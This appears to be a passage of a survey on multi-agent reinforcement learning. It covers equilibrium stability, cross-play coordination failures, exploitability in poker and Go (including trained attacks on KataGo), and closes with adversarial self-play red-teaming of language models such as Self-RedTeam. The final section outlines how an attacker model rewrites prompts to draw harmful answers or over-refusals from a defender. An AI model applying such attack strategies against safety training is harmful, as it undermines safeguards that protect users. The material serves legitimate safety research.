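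Suppose a fault switches the column player entirely to right, and both players then take gradient steps of size 0.01. The row player leaves the top row within 11 steps, which gives the column player a strong reason to return to left. Both players return to the equilibrium after about 150 steps, by which time the row player has earned about 300 less in total than it would have at the equilibrium.

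If the row player is frozen on top, only the column player can correct the fault, and its incentive to do so is just 0.01. Returning to equilibrium takes 10,000 steps, during which the row player loses a total of about 60,000. If the column player is frozen too, the row player loses 12 in every round for the rest of the game. The equilibrium is strict, and therefore asymptotically stable when both agents learn, but this stability does not protect the row player once both policies are fixed.

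Continued learning may not help if the disturbance changes an agent's objective. If one agent in the matching game starts to receive a reward of 1 for differing instead of matching, the game becomes a version of matching pennies. The old equilibrium no longer exists, and the gradient steps that used to restore it now make the agents' strategies cycle.

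## What happens when the other agents were trained differently?

The agents in the previous section trained together, so they had a common equilibrium to return to. A deployed agent often meets agents from another company or training run, and each side may have fully converged, but to a different equilibrium.

### Equilibria that don't fit together

Suppose two drivers on a narrow road play the earlier matching game, in which each receives 10 if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing otherwise. If their starting policies are drawn uniformly at random and they train with the gradient steps from the previous section, they learn to keep left in half of all runs and right in the other half. Two drivers from separate runs therefore choose different sides half the time and receive nothing, even though both runs reached a Nash equilibrium.

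Cross-play tests measure this kind of failure. Researchers train S pairs of agents separately, then have the first agent of each pair play with the second agent of every pair. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) arranges the scores in an S × S table. The average of the diagonal entries is the self-play score, which agents get with the partners they trained with, and the average of the other entries is the cross-play score, which they get with partners from other pairs. If two of four pairs keep left and two keep right, the self-play score is 10. Of the twelve other entries, four are 10 and eight are 0, so the cross-play score is about 3.3.

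The gap widens when agents must agree on more things. If a task requires five two-way conventions and training settles each at random, strangers agree on all five in only one of every 32 meetings on average. However, a gap of zero doesn't prove that agents coordinate well. Drivers who each toss a coin score 5 with both their training partners and strangers.

Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium players reach, or should reach. One answer is the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone, which in the Stag Hunt is both hunting stag. Another is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who picks each action half the time. With the payoffs used earlier, a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag with probability s has an expected payoff of 5s from stag and 4s + 2(1 −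 s) from hare. Stag is better only if s is above 2/3, so hare is risk dominant. If half of all training runs end at each equilibrium, a stag hunter averages 2.5 with partners from other runs and a hare hunter averages 3.

Neither rule helps the drivers, because left and right have identical payoffs. People often solve such problems with a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Agents that start training from random policies have no shared culture on which to base a focal point.

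Agents that weren't trained together can also fail because their training never reached a Nash equilibrium. Agents trained together see only the situations that their joint play produces, so they can have wrong expectations about other situations without losing any reward. *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) mentions a weaker concept, self-confirming equilibrium, for such outcomes. A new partner that plays differently may lead an agent into situations it never learned to handle.

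A team can separate the two causes by measuring the Nash gap of each trained pair. A large gap means the pair missed an equilibrium. If a thorough search for best responses finds almost no gain, a poor cross-play score must come from a clash between equilibria. When the agents share a reward whose maximum is M, the pair's average reward R gives a bound on the gap without a search. No change can gain more than M − R, so the pair forms an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = M − R. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies from different runs are interchangeable, so an agent must have missed an equilibrium if its average payoff against an agent it didn't train with is below the value of the game.

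### Is convergence the right goal?

Long before the large cross-play experiments, *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) proposed two properties that a learning agent should have. A rational learner converges to a best response if the other agents' policies become stationary. A convergent learner always settles on a stationary policy. If every agent has both properties, all their policies become stationary, so each agent converges to a best response to the others. Zhang, Yang and Başar note that the result is a Nash equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso also proposed an algorithm that learns quickly while losing and slowly while winning. They proved that it is rational and showed in experiments that it converges in a number of games.

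In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) doubted that convergence to Nash equilibrium was worth pursuing for its own sake. They observed that most of the proofs covered self-play and did not apply to agents that learn by different procedures. In a critical survey three years earlier, the same researchers had argued that a Nash equilibrium has "no prescriptive force". It is a point where learning could stop, but it doesn't determine what an agent should do before then. If there are several equilibria, the agents also need outside help to pick the same one, and a theorem that assumes such help leaves much of the coordination problem unsolved.

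They also pointed out that an agent's behaviour teaches its partner something. Their example is this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player 1 more than up, whatever the column player does. A column player who expects down plays left, so the only equilibrium is down-left, with payoffs of 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. But if the row player keeps playing up, an attentive column player can learn to choose right, and they then earn 3 and 2. A learner that is rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense can't settle on up, because down is the best response to every fixed policy. It therefore misses the extra point it could earn by continuing to play up.

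Fudenberg and Levine note that this argument applies less to large populations whose members meet at random, because a player who is unlikely to meet the same partner again soon has little reason to teach. A delivery robot that works with the same colleague all year has much more to gain from teaching than a car that passes thousands of strangers.

Shoham and colleagues' other example was a rock-paper-scissors championship that drew 495 people to Toronto in 2005. They argued that a player who used the equilibrium strategy would not win such a tournament. Fudenberg and Levine replied that the population as a whole may still resemble an equilibrium, so the winner's strategy is the wrong thing to examine. For example, if a third of the entrants always play rock, a third paper and a third scissors, no strategy has a positive expected payoff against a random entrant, even though someone still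 wins the tournament.

### Criteria that name the opponents

Shoham and colleagues preferred to ask how well a learner does against a stated class of opponents. Powers and Shoham had turned this into three requirements in 2005:

- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent in the target class, the learner's average payoff comes within ε of the best possible.
- **Safety:** against any other opponent, it earns at least its security level minus ε.
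- **Auto-compatibility:** it does well when it plays with copies of itself.

They gave an algorithm that meets all three in repeated two-player games when the target class consists of stationary opponents. Later work extended the results to opponents that react to recent play and to games with more than two players.

In the driving game, the security level is 5, because a driver who tosses a coin matches half the time whatever the other does. A learner that meets the three requirements would earn nearly 10 a round with any driver who always keeps to one side, and at least about 5 with everyone else. A proof of convergence in self-play gives no such guarantees about strangers. However, a partner that learns by an unfamiliar method may fall outside the target class, and then the learner is sure of only about half the available reward. The guarantees also require repeated meetings, because a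 driver who meets each stranger once has no time to find out which side the other prefers.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) still defended convergence. In *AWESOME*, they wrote that a satisfactory learner must at least learn a best response to stationary opponents and converge to a Nash equilibrium in self-play. They argued that in some settings an equilibrium of the one-shot game is the only sensible outcome, so a learner should be able to reach one. They added that a stationary partner might play badly because someone programmed it by hand, it is defective, or it is content with a modest payoff.

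Their algorithm, AWESOME, has both properties in repeated games with any finite number of players and actions. Each agent is given the payoffs and computes an equilibrium before play begins. It then divides play into epochs and, after each one, checks whether every player's action frequencies fit the equilibrium probabilities. If they don't, it tests whether the other players behaved the same way in two consecutive epochs. If they did, it moves towards a best response. Otherwise, it discards its history and returns to the equilibrium it computed.

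Chance alone can trigger a restart. If an epoch has 100 rounds and the tolerance is 0.1, a player who chooses between two actions with even odds fails the test about 6 per cent of the time. If the epoch length and tolerance stayed fixed, the agents would keep restarting forever. AWESOME tightens the tolerance but lengthens the epochs quickly enough that the agents have a positive probability of never restarting again.

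The proof assumes that all AWESOME agents compute the same equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this natural because the agents run the same algorithm, but agents from different developers may not compute the same one. If there are finitely many equilibria, each agent could pick one at random after every restart, which gives them some chance of agreeing. AWESOME has less trouble with a partner whose strategy is fixed. If it computed the equilibrium where both keep left and then met a driver who always keeps right, it would eventually keep right too. The failure in the driving game is hardest to repair when both agents have stopped learning.

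The two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Fudenberg and Levine agreed that researchers had rushed to equilibrium, and that convergence shouldn't be the main reason to study a learning rule. They noted that Nash had recognised that players in general games need some way to coordinate their expectations. Stone (2007) raised a different objection in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, arguing that the field is broader than a game-theoretic framing allows.

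*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes aiming instead for convergence to a Pareto-optimal outcome, where no agent could do better without another doing worse. In the Stag Hunt, this rules out the equilibrium where both hunt hare. A stricter target is the equilibrium with the highest total welfare, though agents with different ideas of fairness may disagree about which that is. In the driving game, both equilibria meet even the stricter target, so the drivers still don't know which side to choose.

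### The founding experiments, 2017 to 2021

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents depend on the partners they trained with. Two agents moved around a grid, each seeing only part of it, and earned a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. The agents learned independently, and the researchers then paired agents from separate runs. The average score was 30.44 for agents that had trained together and 20.03 for agents that had not, a loss of 34.2 per cent. Lanctot and colleagues call this measure joint policy correlation, and found that the loss was larger when agents could see less.

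They attribute the loss to overfitting, meaning that each agent had adapted too closely to its training partner. That can happen whether or not the agents are at an equilibrium, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether these agents were. The shared-reward shortcut doesn't apply either, because only the agent that fires the beam earns the point.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied human partners in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen and a reward for the soups they deliver. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained with such a model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Mismatched equilibria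 are probably only part of the explanation. People also make mistakes and may not play any equilibrium, while a self-play agent has learned to expect a partner as skilled as itself.

The cause is clearer in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and use a limited supply of hints to earn up to 25 points together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) found that self-play agents averaged about 24 points with their training partners and fewer than 3 with agents from other runs. Since the maximum score is 25, neither agent in a trained pair could have gained more than about 1 point by changing its policy, so the pairs were ε-Nash equilibria with ε of about 1. Yet the agents scored about 21 points less with new partners, nearly all because of incompatible conventions, such as what a partner should do after a hint about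 a red card.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained without human data on versions of Diplomacy that don't allow negotiation. In a two-player version, it became stronger than the best human players. In the full seven-player game, its strategy proved incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria. They can't prove it, because nobody can compute exact best responses in a game that large, and the program may have lost partly because it hadn't reached an equilibrium. But the theory predicts this contrast, since equilibria are interchangeable only in the two-player version.

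### Training for strangers

Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. Each way of training for it depends on an assumption about who the partner will be.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, stops agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. During training, it separately shuffles each player's labels for options that are equivalent under the rules, such as the colours in Hanabi, so an agent can't rely on "red" meaning the same thing to its partner. They illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match one time in nine and get about 0.11 on average. With Other-Play, agents can't tell the nine levers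 apart, so they learn to pull the tenth and get 0.9 with any other Other-Play agent.

In Hanabi, Other-Play combined with an extra prediction task raised the cross-play score to about 22. But in the lever game, an Other-Play agent that pulls the tenth lever earns nothing when paired with a self-play agent that pulls a different one. The method also gives agents no way to agree on a side in the driving game, where relabelling makes left and right equivalent and there is no third option.

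Lanctot and colleagues instead give the agent many training partners. Their method, policy-space response oracles, starts with one random policy per player and then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the payoffs of all combinations of the policies found so far.
2. Use those payoffs to choose a mixture of policies for each player.
3. Train a new policy for each player as an approximate best response to the others' mixtures.
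4. Add the new policies to the collection.

If the mixture contains only the others' latest finished policies, the method becomes iterated best response. If it contains only the policies that the others are still training, the method becomes independent learning. If it weights all past policies equally, the method becomes fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium mixture can overfit to one equilibrium in general-sum games. Even in zero-sum games, these responses may do poorly in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. Their mixtures therefore always give every policy some minimum probability. A faster, parallel version of the method reduced the loss in joint policy correlation from 34.2 to 5.5 per cent.

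Training with varied partners can prepare an agent only for behaviour that resembles theirs. It helps most when the agent can tell early which kind of partner it has. For example, a driver trained with both drivers who keep left and drivers who keep right can learn to match an approaching car if it sees the car in time, but it can only hedge if it has to choose a side before seeing the car.

| Method | Training partners | Assumption about a stranger |
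|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of the agent | It learned the same conventions |
| Other-Play (Hu and colleagues) | Copies with equivalent options relabelled | It also avoids arbitrary choices between equivalent options |
| Policy-space response oracles (Lanctot and colleagues) | A mixture of earlier policies | It resembles some of those policies |
| Human models (Carroll and colleagues) | A program that imitates people | It plays like the people who supplied the data |

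### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work examines whether ordinary cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs of one algorithm, is a hard enough test. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) points out that an agent may have hidden knowledge of these supposedly unfamiliar partners because they share its network design and training procedure. The paper also uses a test that Lucas and Allen proposed in 2022, which pairs the agent with 40 others from four kinds of self-play training. None of these others were designed for unfamiliar partners, so the test doesn't assume that both sides were trained to work with strangers.

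Small programming choices could also lead seemingly independent agents to learn the same convention. Suppose every run of one team's program learns to keep left, and every run of another team's version of the same algorithm learns to keep right. Each team would measure a perfect cross-play score of 10, but agents from different teams would score 0 together. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* proposes testing for this with cross-implementation cross-play. Researchers train several runs of each implementation, discard implementations whose agents do poorly even with their own training partners, and then pair agents from different remaining implementations.

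*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) pairs agents that learned by different methods. In one task, an agent joins three partners that another method trained. Agents from most earlier methods did substantially worse in such mixed groups than with partners from separate runs of their own method. Agents trained with the paper's own method, SBC, still scored high. SBC is based on blocking certain states during training, which leads partners to develop a wider range of conventions. SBC agents often scored higher with another method's agents than those agents did in cross-play among themselves, so a flexible agent can apparently make up for some of its partners' rigidity. The partners in these tests came from known training methods, and their conventions may be less varied than those of people.

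The largest gap in the evidence is still how well agents work with human partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers routinely use cross-play with artificial partners to predict teamwork with people, but rarely check whether both rank the agents in the same order. In the planned study, 100 participants will play alone and then ten times with each of four types of agent. The study will compare each person's results with their own baseline, so that differences in skill between participants don't obscure differences between agents.

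## How exploitable are trained game-playing agents?

The cross-play tests in the previous section pair an agent with others it did not train with, but none of those were trained specifically to make it fail. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could gain against the agent, and therefore how far the agent falls short of the equilibrium guarantee.

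In a small game, researchers can calculate exactly which opponent policy wins the most against an agent, but in a large game they have to train an opponent, and its winnings give only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

### An exact calculation in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker uses a deck of one jack, one queen and one king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player either checks or bets another chip. After a check, the second player may bet. A player facing a bet must match it or fold, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

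At equilibrium, the second player bluffs with a jack a third of the time after a check. Suppose it never bluffs but otherwise keeps to its equilibrium policy. A computer can find the first player's best response by working backwards from the end of the hand. At each decision, it weights each card the second player might hold by the probability that the second player would have acted as it did with that card, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. With a queen, for example, the first player should now check, then fold to any bet, because the second player would bet only with a king.

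| First player's card | Average payoff at equilibrium | Best average payoff if the second player never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | 0 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 |
| All cards | −1/18 | 1/18 |

The first player gains 1/9 of a chip per hand, so the second player's exploitability is 1/9, or about 0.11.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a standard way to find equilibria in such games. It works with information sets, which are groups of positions that look the same to a player, such as holding a queen and facing a bet. For each information set, CFR adds up how much more each action would have earned than the player's current policy, and this total is the action's regret. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If betting has a regret of 3 and checking has a regret of 1, the player bets three-quarters of the time.

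CFR is called "counterfactual" because it weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to the information set if the player tried to reach it. A player therefore keeps learning about situations that its current policy avoids. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies approach an equilibrium, by the no-regret argument given earlier.

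A variant called CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero after every iteration. If calling has a total regret of −100 and then starts to earn 1 more per iteration than the current policy, ordinary CFR needs 100 iterations before it begins to call, whereas CFR+ does so almost at once. CFR+ also gives later policies more weight in the average.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests CFR and CFR+ in Kuhn poker and measures the Nash gap, which is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. CFR+ got below 0.01 within 340 iterations and ordinary CFR within 930. After 2,000 iterations, the gap was 0.0076 for CFR+ and 0.0090 for CFR. The theorem for CFR gives a much looser upper bound of about 1.5 at 2,000 iterations, assuming its unspecified constant is 1.

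Fictitious play stayed at about 0.33, although its average strategies provably converge in two-player zero-sum games. The tested version departed from the proof in one detail, treating all the cards the opponent might hold as equally likely even when the opponent's actions made some more likely than others.

The survey also credits CFR+ with essentially solving two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with about 3 × 10¹⁷ states. The resulting program, Cepheus (2015), has an exploitability below 0.001 big blinds per game, which means that even a perfect opponent would win less than that from it on average. The big blind is the larger of the game's two forced bets. Deep CFR, which replaces the table of regrets with a neural network, had an exploitability of 0.037 big blinds in a different version of hold'em.

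### Seven methods on five larger games

Until recently, most papers on neural-network methods reported exact exploitability only for tiny games, often Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) introduced software that calculates exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

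They compared seven methods. Three build on game-theoretic algorithms with convergence proofs. Neural fictitious self-play builds on fictitious play, ESCHER on CFR, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), described in the previous section, on the double oracle algorithm. A fourth, R-NaD, comes from Perolat and colleagues' work on penalties with a moving reference policy. The other three, PPO, PPG and MMD, are generic policy gradient methods that raise expected reward, limit the size of each update and add a bonus for random play.

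For each method and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three runs each. They then ran each of the five best settings ten more times, for 7,000 runs in total, each 10 million steps long. The generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about as well as one another. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched or approached them in some cases but usually did worse. PSRO did badly in most games and ESCHER in all of them.

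Rudolph and colleagues report half the Nash gap, which equals the average winnings of a worst-case opponent that plays each role half the time. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so a value of 0 means the opponent can only break even, and a value of 1 means it wins every game. The table compares PSRO with two methods that store a policy for every information set.

| Game | Discounted CFR, 512 iterations | Fictitious play, 512 iterations | PSRO, level reached by the best tenth of settings | PSRO, median setting |
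|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0004 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The software's description omits the division by two, so the figures for discounted CFR and fictitious play may be half as large on this scale.

Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of MMD and measured its approximate exploitability at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. An opponent with an average payoff of 0.20 wins 60 per cent of its games if none are drawn. MMD was far less exploitable than PSRO but at least 100 times as exploitable as discounted CFR, which goes through the whole game at each iteration and requires the game's complete rules.

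These results suggest that a convergence proof for a tabular method is weak evidence of how well a neural-network version will perform on a limited training budget. Double oracle's exploitability goes to zero with more iterations, but each iteration of PSRO requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, so 10 million steps allow few iterations. ESCHER avoids the noisy estimates of earlier neural versions of CFR by collecting data with uniformly random play, but random play makes it hard to cover the positions that matter.

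The theory was still useful for choosing settings. The generic methods did best with a weight of 0.05 to 0.2 on the bonus for random play, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. That bonus resembles the entropy penalty, described earlier, that makes learners converge in zero-sum games. A team that used the defaults might wrongly conclude that policy gradient methods don't work in such games.

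Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison has limits. They had predicted the result and tuned the competing methods themselves, though they published all the runs. They tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, and four of the five games are similar. Early tests suggested that every method would keep improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking might change with more training.

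### Training an opponent for Go

In Go, the evidence comes from attackers that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through continuations. Its developers measure search in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

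The attacker started from random play and trained against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it faced stronger versions, and later ones that used more search.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

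Repeating the training against the corrected program revealed a second, much more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Training this cyclic attack took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, and the attack won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search reduces the weakness, but no practical amount removes it. The attack still won 82 per cent of games at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, where a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58 and 84 per cent.

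The attacker loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from its games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Others have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way.

If an attacker plays each colour equally often and wins a share w of its games, its opponent's exploitability is at least 2w − 1 on Rudolph and colleagues' scale. A win rate of 97 per cent against KataGo therefore means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94, close to the maximum. A win rate below 50 per cent gives no useful bound, because exploitability is never negative, but it can still reveal a serious weakness if amateurs beat the attacker.

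Before the attack on KataGo, Timbers and others had trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, another self-play program, as Wang and colleagues describe. The attacker won 90 per cent of Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that needs less computation. It searches for situations in which an agent fails, rather than training an opponent. However, an opponent may not be able to bring about the situations it finds.

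### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. The original attacker's win rate fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against a version from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they retrained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained this program from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768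 visits.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
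| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Training this attacker took 6 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack became less effective as KataGo searched more.

Over the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against when it used 16 visits or more. But new attackers found variants with a ring of a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside it. People find these variants similar and about equally easy to handle.

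Retraining did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, but at 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent of games. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computation against a retrained KataGo, and they think enough retraining might make attacks require too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues identify the search for attacks as the bottleneck, because it took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

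The original cyclic attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, even though it had never been trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the weakness, and suggest that self-play is a likely cause. An agent trained only against an opponent with the same weaknesses has little chance to discover them.

Researchers have continued to use the cyclic attacker to test new networks, including the transformer-based ones in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Tseng and colleagues cite a hybrid of transformer and convolutional networks that was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some cyclic positions.

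### Why the theorem doesn't protect the program

The attacks show that KataGo's policy is far from an equilibrium. The convergence proofs cover idealised forms of self-play, such as fictitious play with exact best responses, and KataGo's training differs from these forms in several ways.

One difference is which positions training covers. Suppose a program makes a mistake in some position that turns a sure win into a loss, lowering its payoff by 2, and self-play reaches that position once in a million games. Correcting the mistake would raise the program's average payoff in training by only 0.000002 per game, but an attacker that can steer every game to that position would gain 2 each time. Several of the theorems described earlier exclude this case by assuming that training starts often enough in the states that a best response would visit.

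Adding the missing positions to training isn't enough, because Go has too many positions to store the right move for each one, so a neural network has to generalise. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. The defences in the table above partly fit this explanation, since the retrained networks handled the rings they had seen but not slightly different ones. But the vision transformer also failed, so a local rule learned by a convolutional network can't be the whole cause.

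Training is also finite. KataGo's took more than 15,000 GPU-days, but many convergence theorems describe what happens as training continues forever, or after more steps than anyone could run for Go.

Without an exact best response, developers can't tell how exploitable a program still is. During the nine rounds, the attackers trained against three of the KataGo versions did poorly, which made the defence look effective. The final attacker then beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. Enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo widely since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

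Both teams suggest that methods designed to approach equilibrium, such as PSRO and R-NaD, might be more robust than ordinary self-play. Rudolph and colleagues' results give little support for this. But they used games with hidden information and short training runs, so their results don't settle the question for Go.

### Stratego and poker

In Stratego, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. The game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game in 2022 by self-play with a neural-network version of R-NaD. The news article *Stratego Master* reports that DeepNash won 97 per cent of 800 games against other programs and 84 per cent of its games against expert players on the Gravon website.

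DeepMind (2022) wrote that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. That would be true if the trained agent were close to an equilibrium, but the convergence proof covers an idealised version of the method without a neural network. DeepNash's 84 per cent win rate came from ordinary games against people. KataGo's record against people was at least as impressive before Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat it.

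Ataraxos, a newer program, faced an opponent with more reason to look for weaknesses. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Niemeijer had three weeks to play the 20 games, knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and earned an extra $100 for each win. Training used self-play and cost a few thousand dollars. It started with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then reduced both together.

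The match is better evidence of robustness than ordinary games, because Niemeijer could study a fixed opponent and change his approach. But 20 games is little time for a person to find a weakness like KataGo's, and a trained attacker might do better than he did.

Simple policy gradient methods have also produced strong play elsewhere. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play, with rewards only for winning and losing, to train a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This fits Rudolph and colleagues' finding that generic methods can compete. But the program still lost about a quarter of its games to one player and a third to the other, and these scores don't measure how much an opponent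 trained specifically to beat it would win.

The best-known poker programs since Cepheus have weaker guarantees than it does. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em by using CFR to recalculate its policy during play. That game has about 10¹⁶¹ states, far too many to calculate the policy's exploitability exactly, which is possible in Kuhn poker.

Pluribus (2019) extended this success to six-player no-limit hold'em, where even an exact equilibrium wouldn't protect a player from opponents who team up, as in the majority game described earlier. Exploitability as defined here doesn't apply either, because the game has no single value to measure a shortfall from. The evidence for Pluribus is therefore its winnings against the professionals it played, who had no agreement to team up against it.

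## Does the guarantee hold for language models trained against attackers?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a carefully worded prompt can still draw out a harmful answer. Developers usually respond by searching for such prompts, a practice called red-teaming, and then training the model on the ones that worked. Attackers can then look for new weaknesses in the retrained model. Some researchers therefore train an attacker and a defender together, and argue that the defender would be safe at an equilibrium between the two.

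Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They model a conversation as a zero-sum game and build collections of attackers and defenders with policy-space response oracles, the method described earlier that repeatedly adds approximate best responses. They prove convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that training finds each best response, except for the effect of a variety bonus that fades to zero. In their experiments, they trained small language models with reinforcement learning, which isn't guaranteed to find those best responses. Their definition of an approximate equilibrium within the collections also considers only switches to models already in them, so it doesn't rule out a stronger attacker outside them.

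### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe each round as follows:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make it harder for the defender to handle correctly.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it.
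3. A separate model, the judge, labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, the answer as harmful or harmless, and the answer as a refusal or not.
4. Both roles receive rewards based on these labels, and training updates the shared model.

Before acting, each role writes out reasoning that the other never sees. The attacker wins points if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

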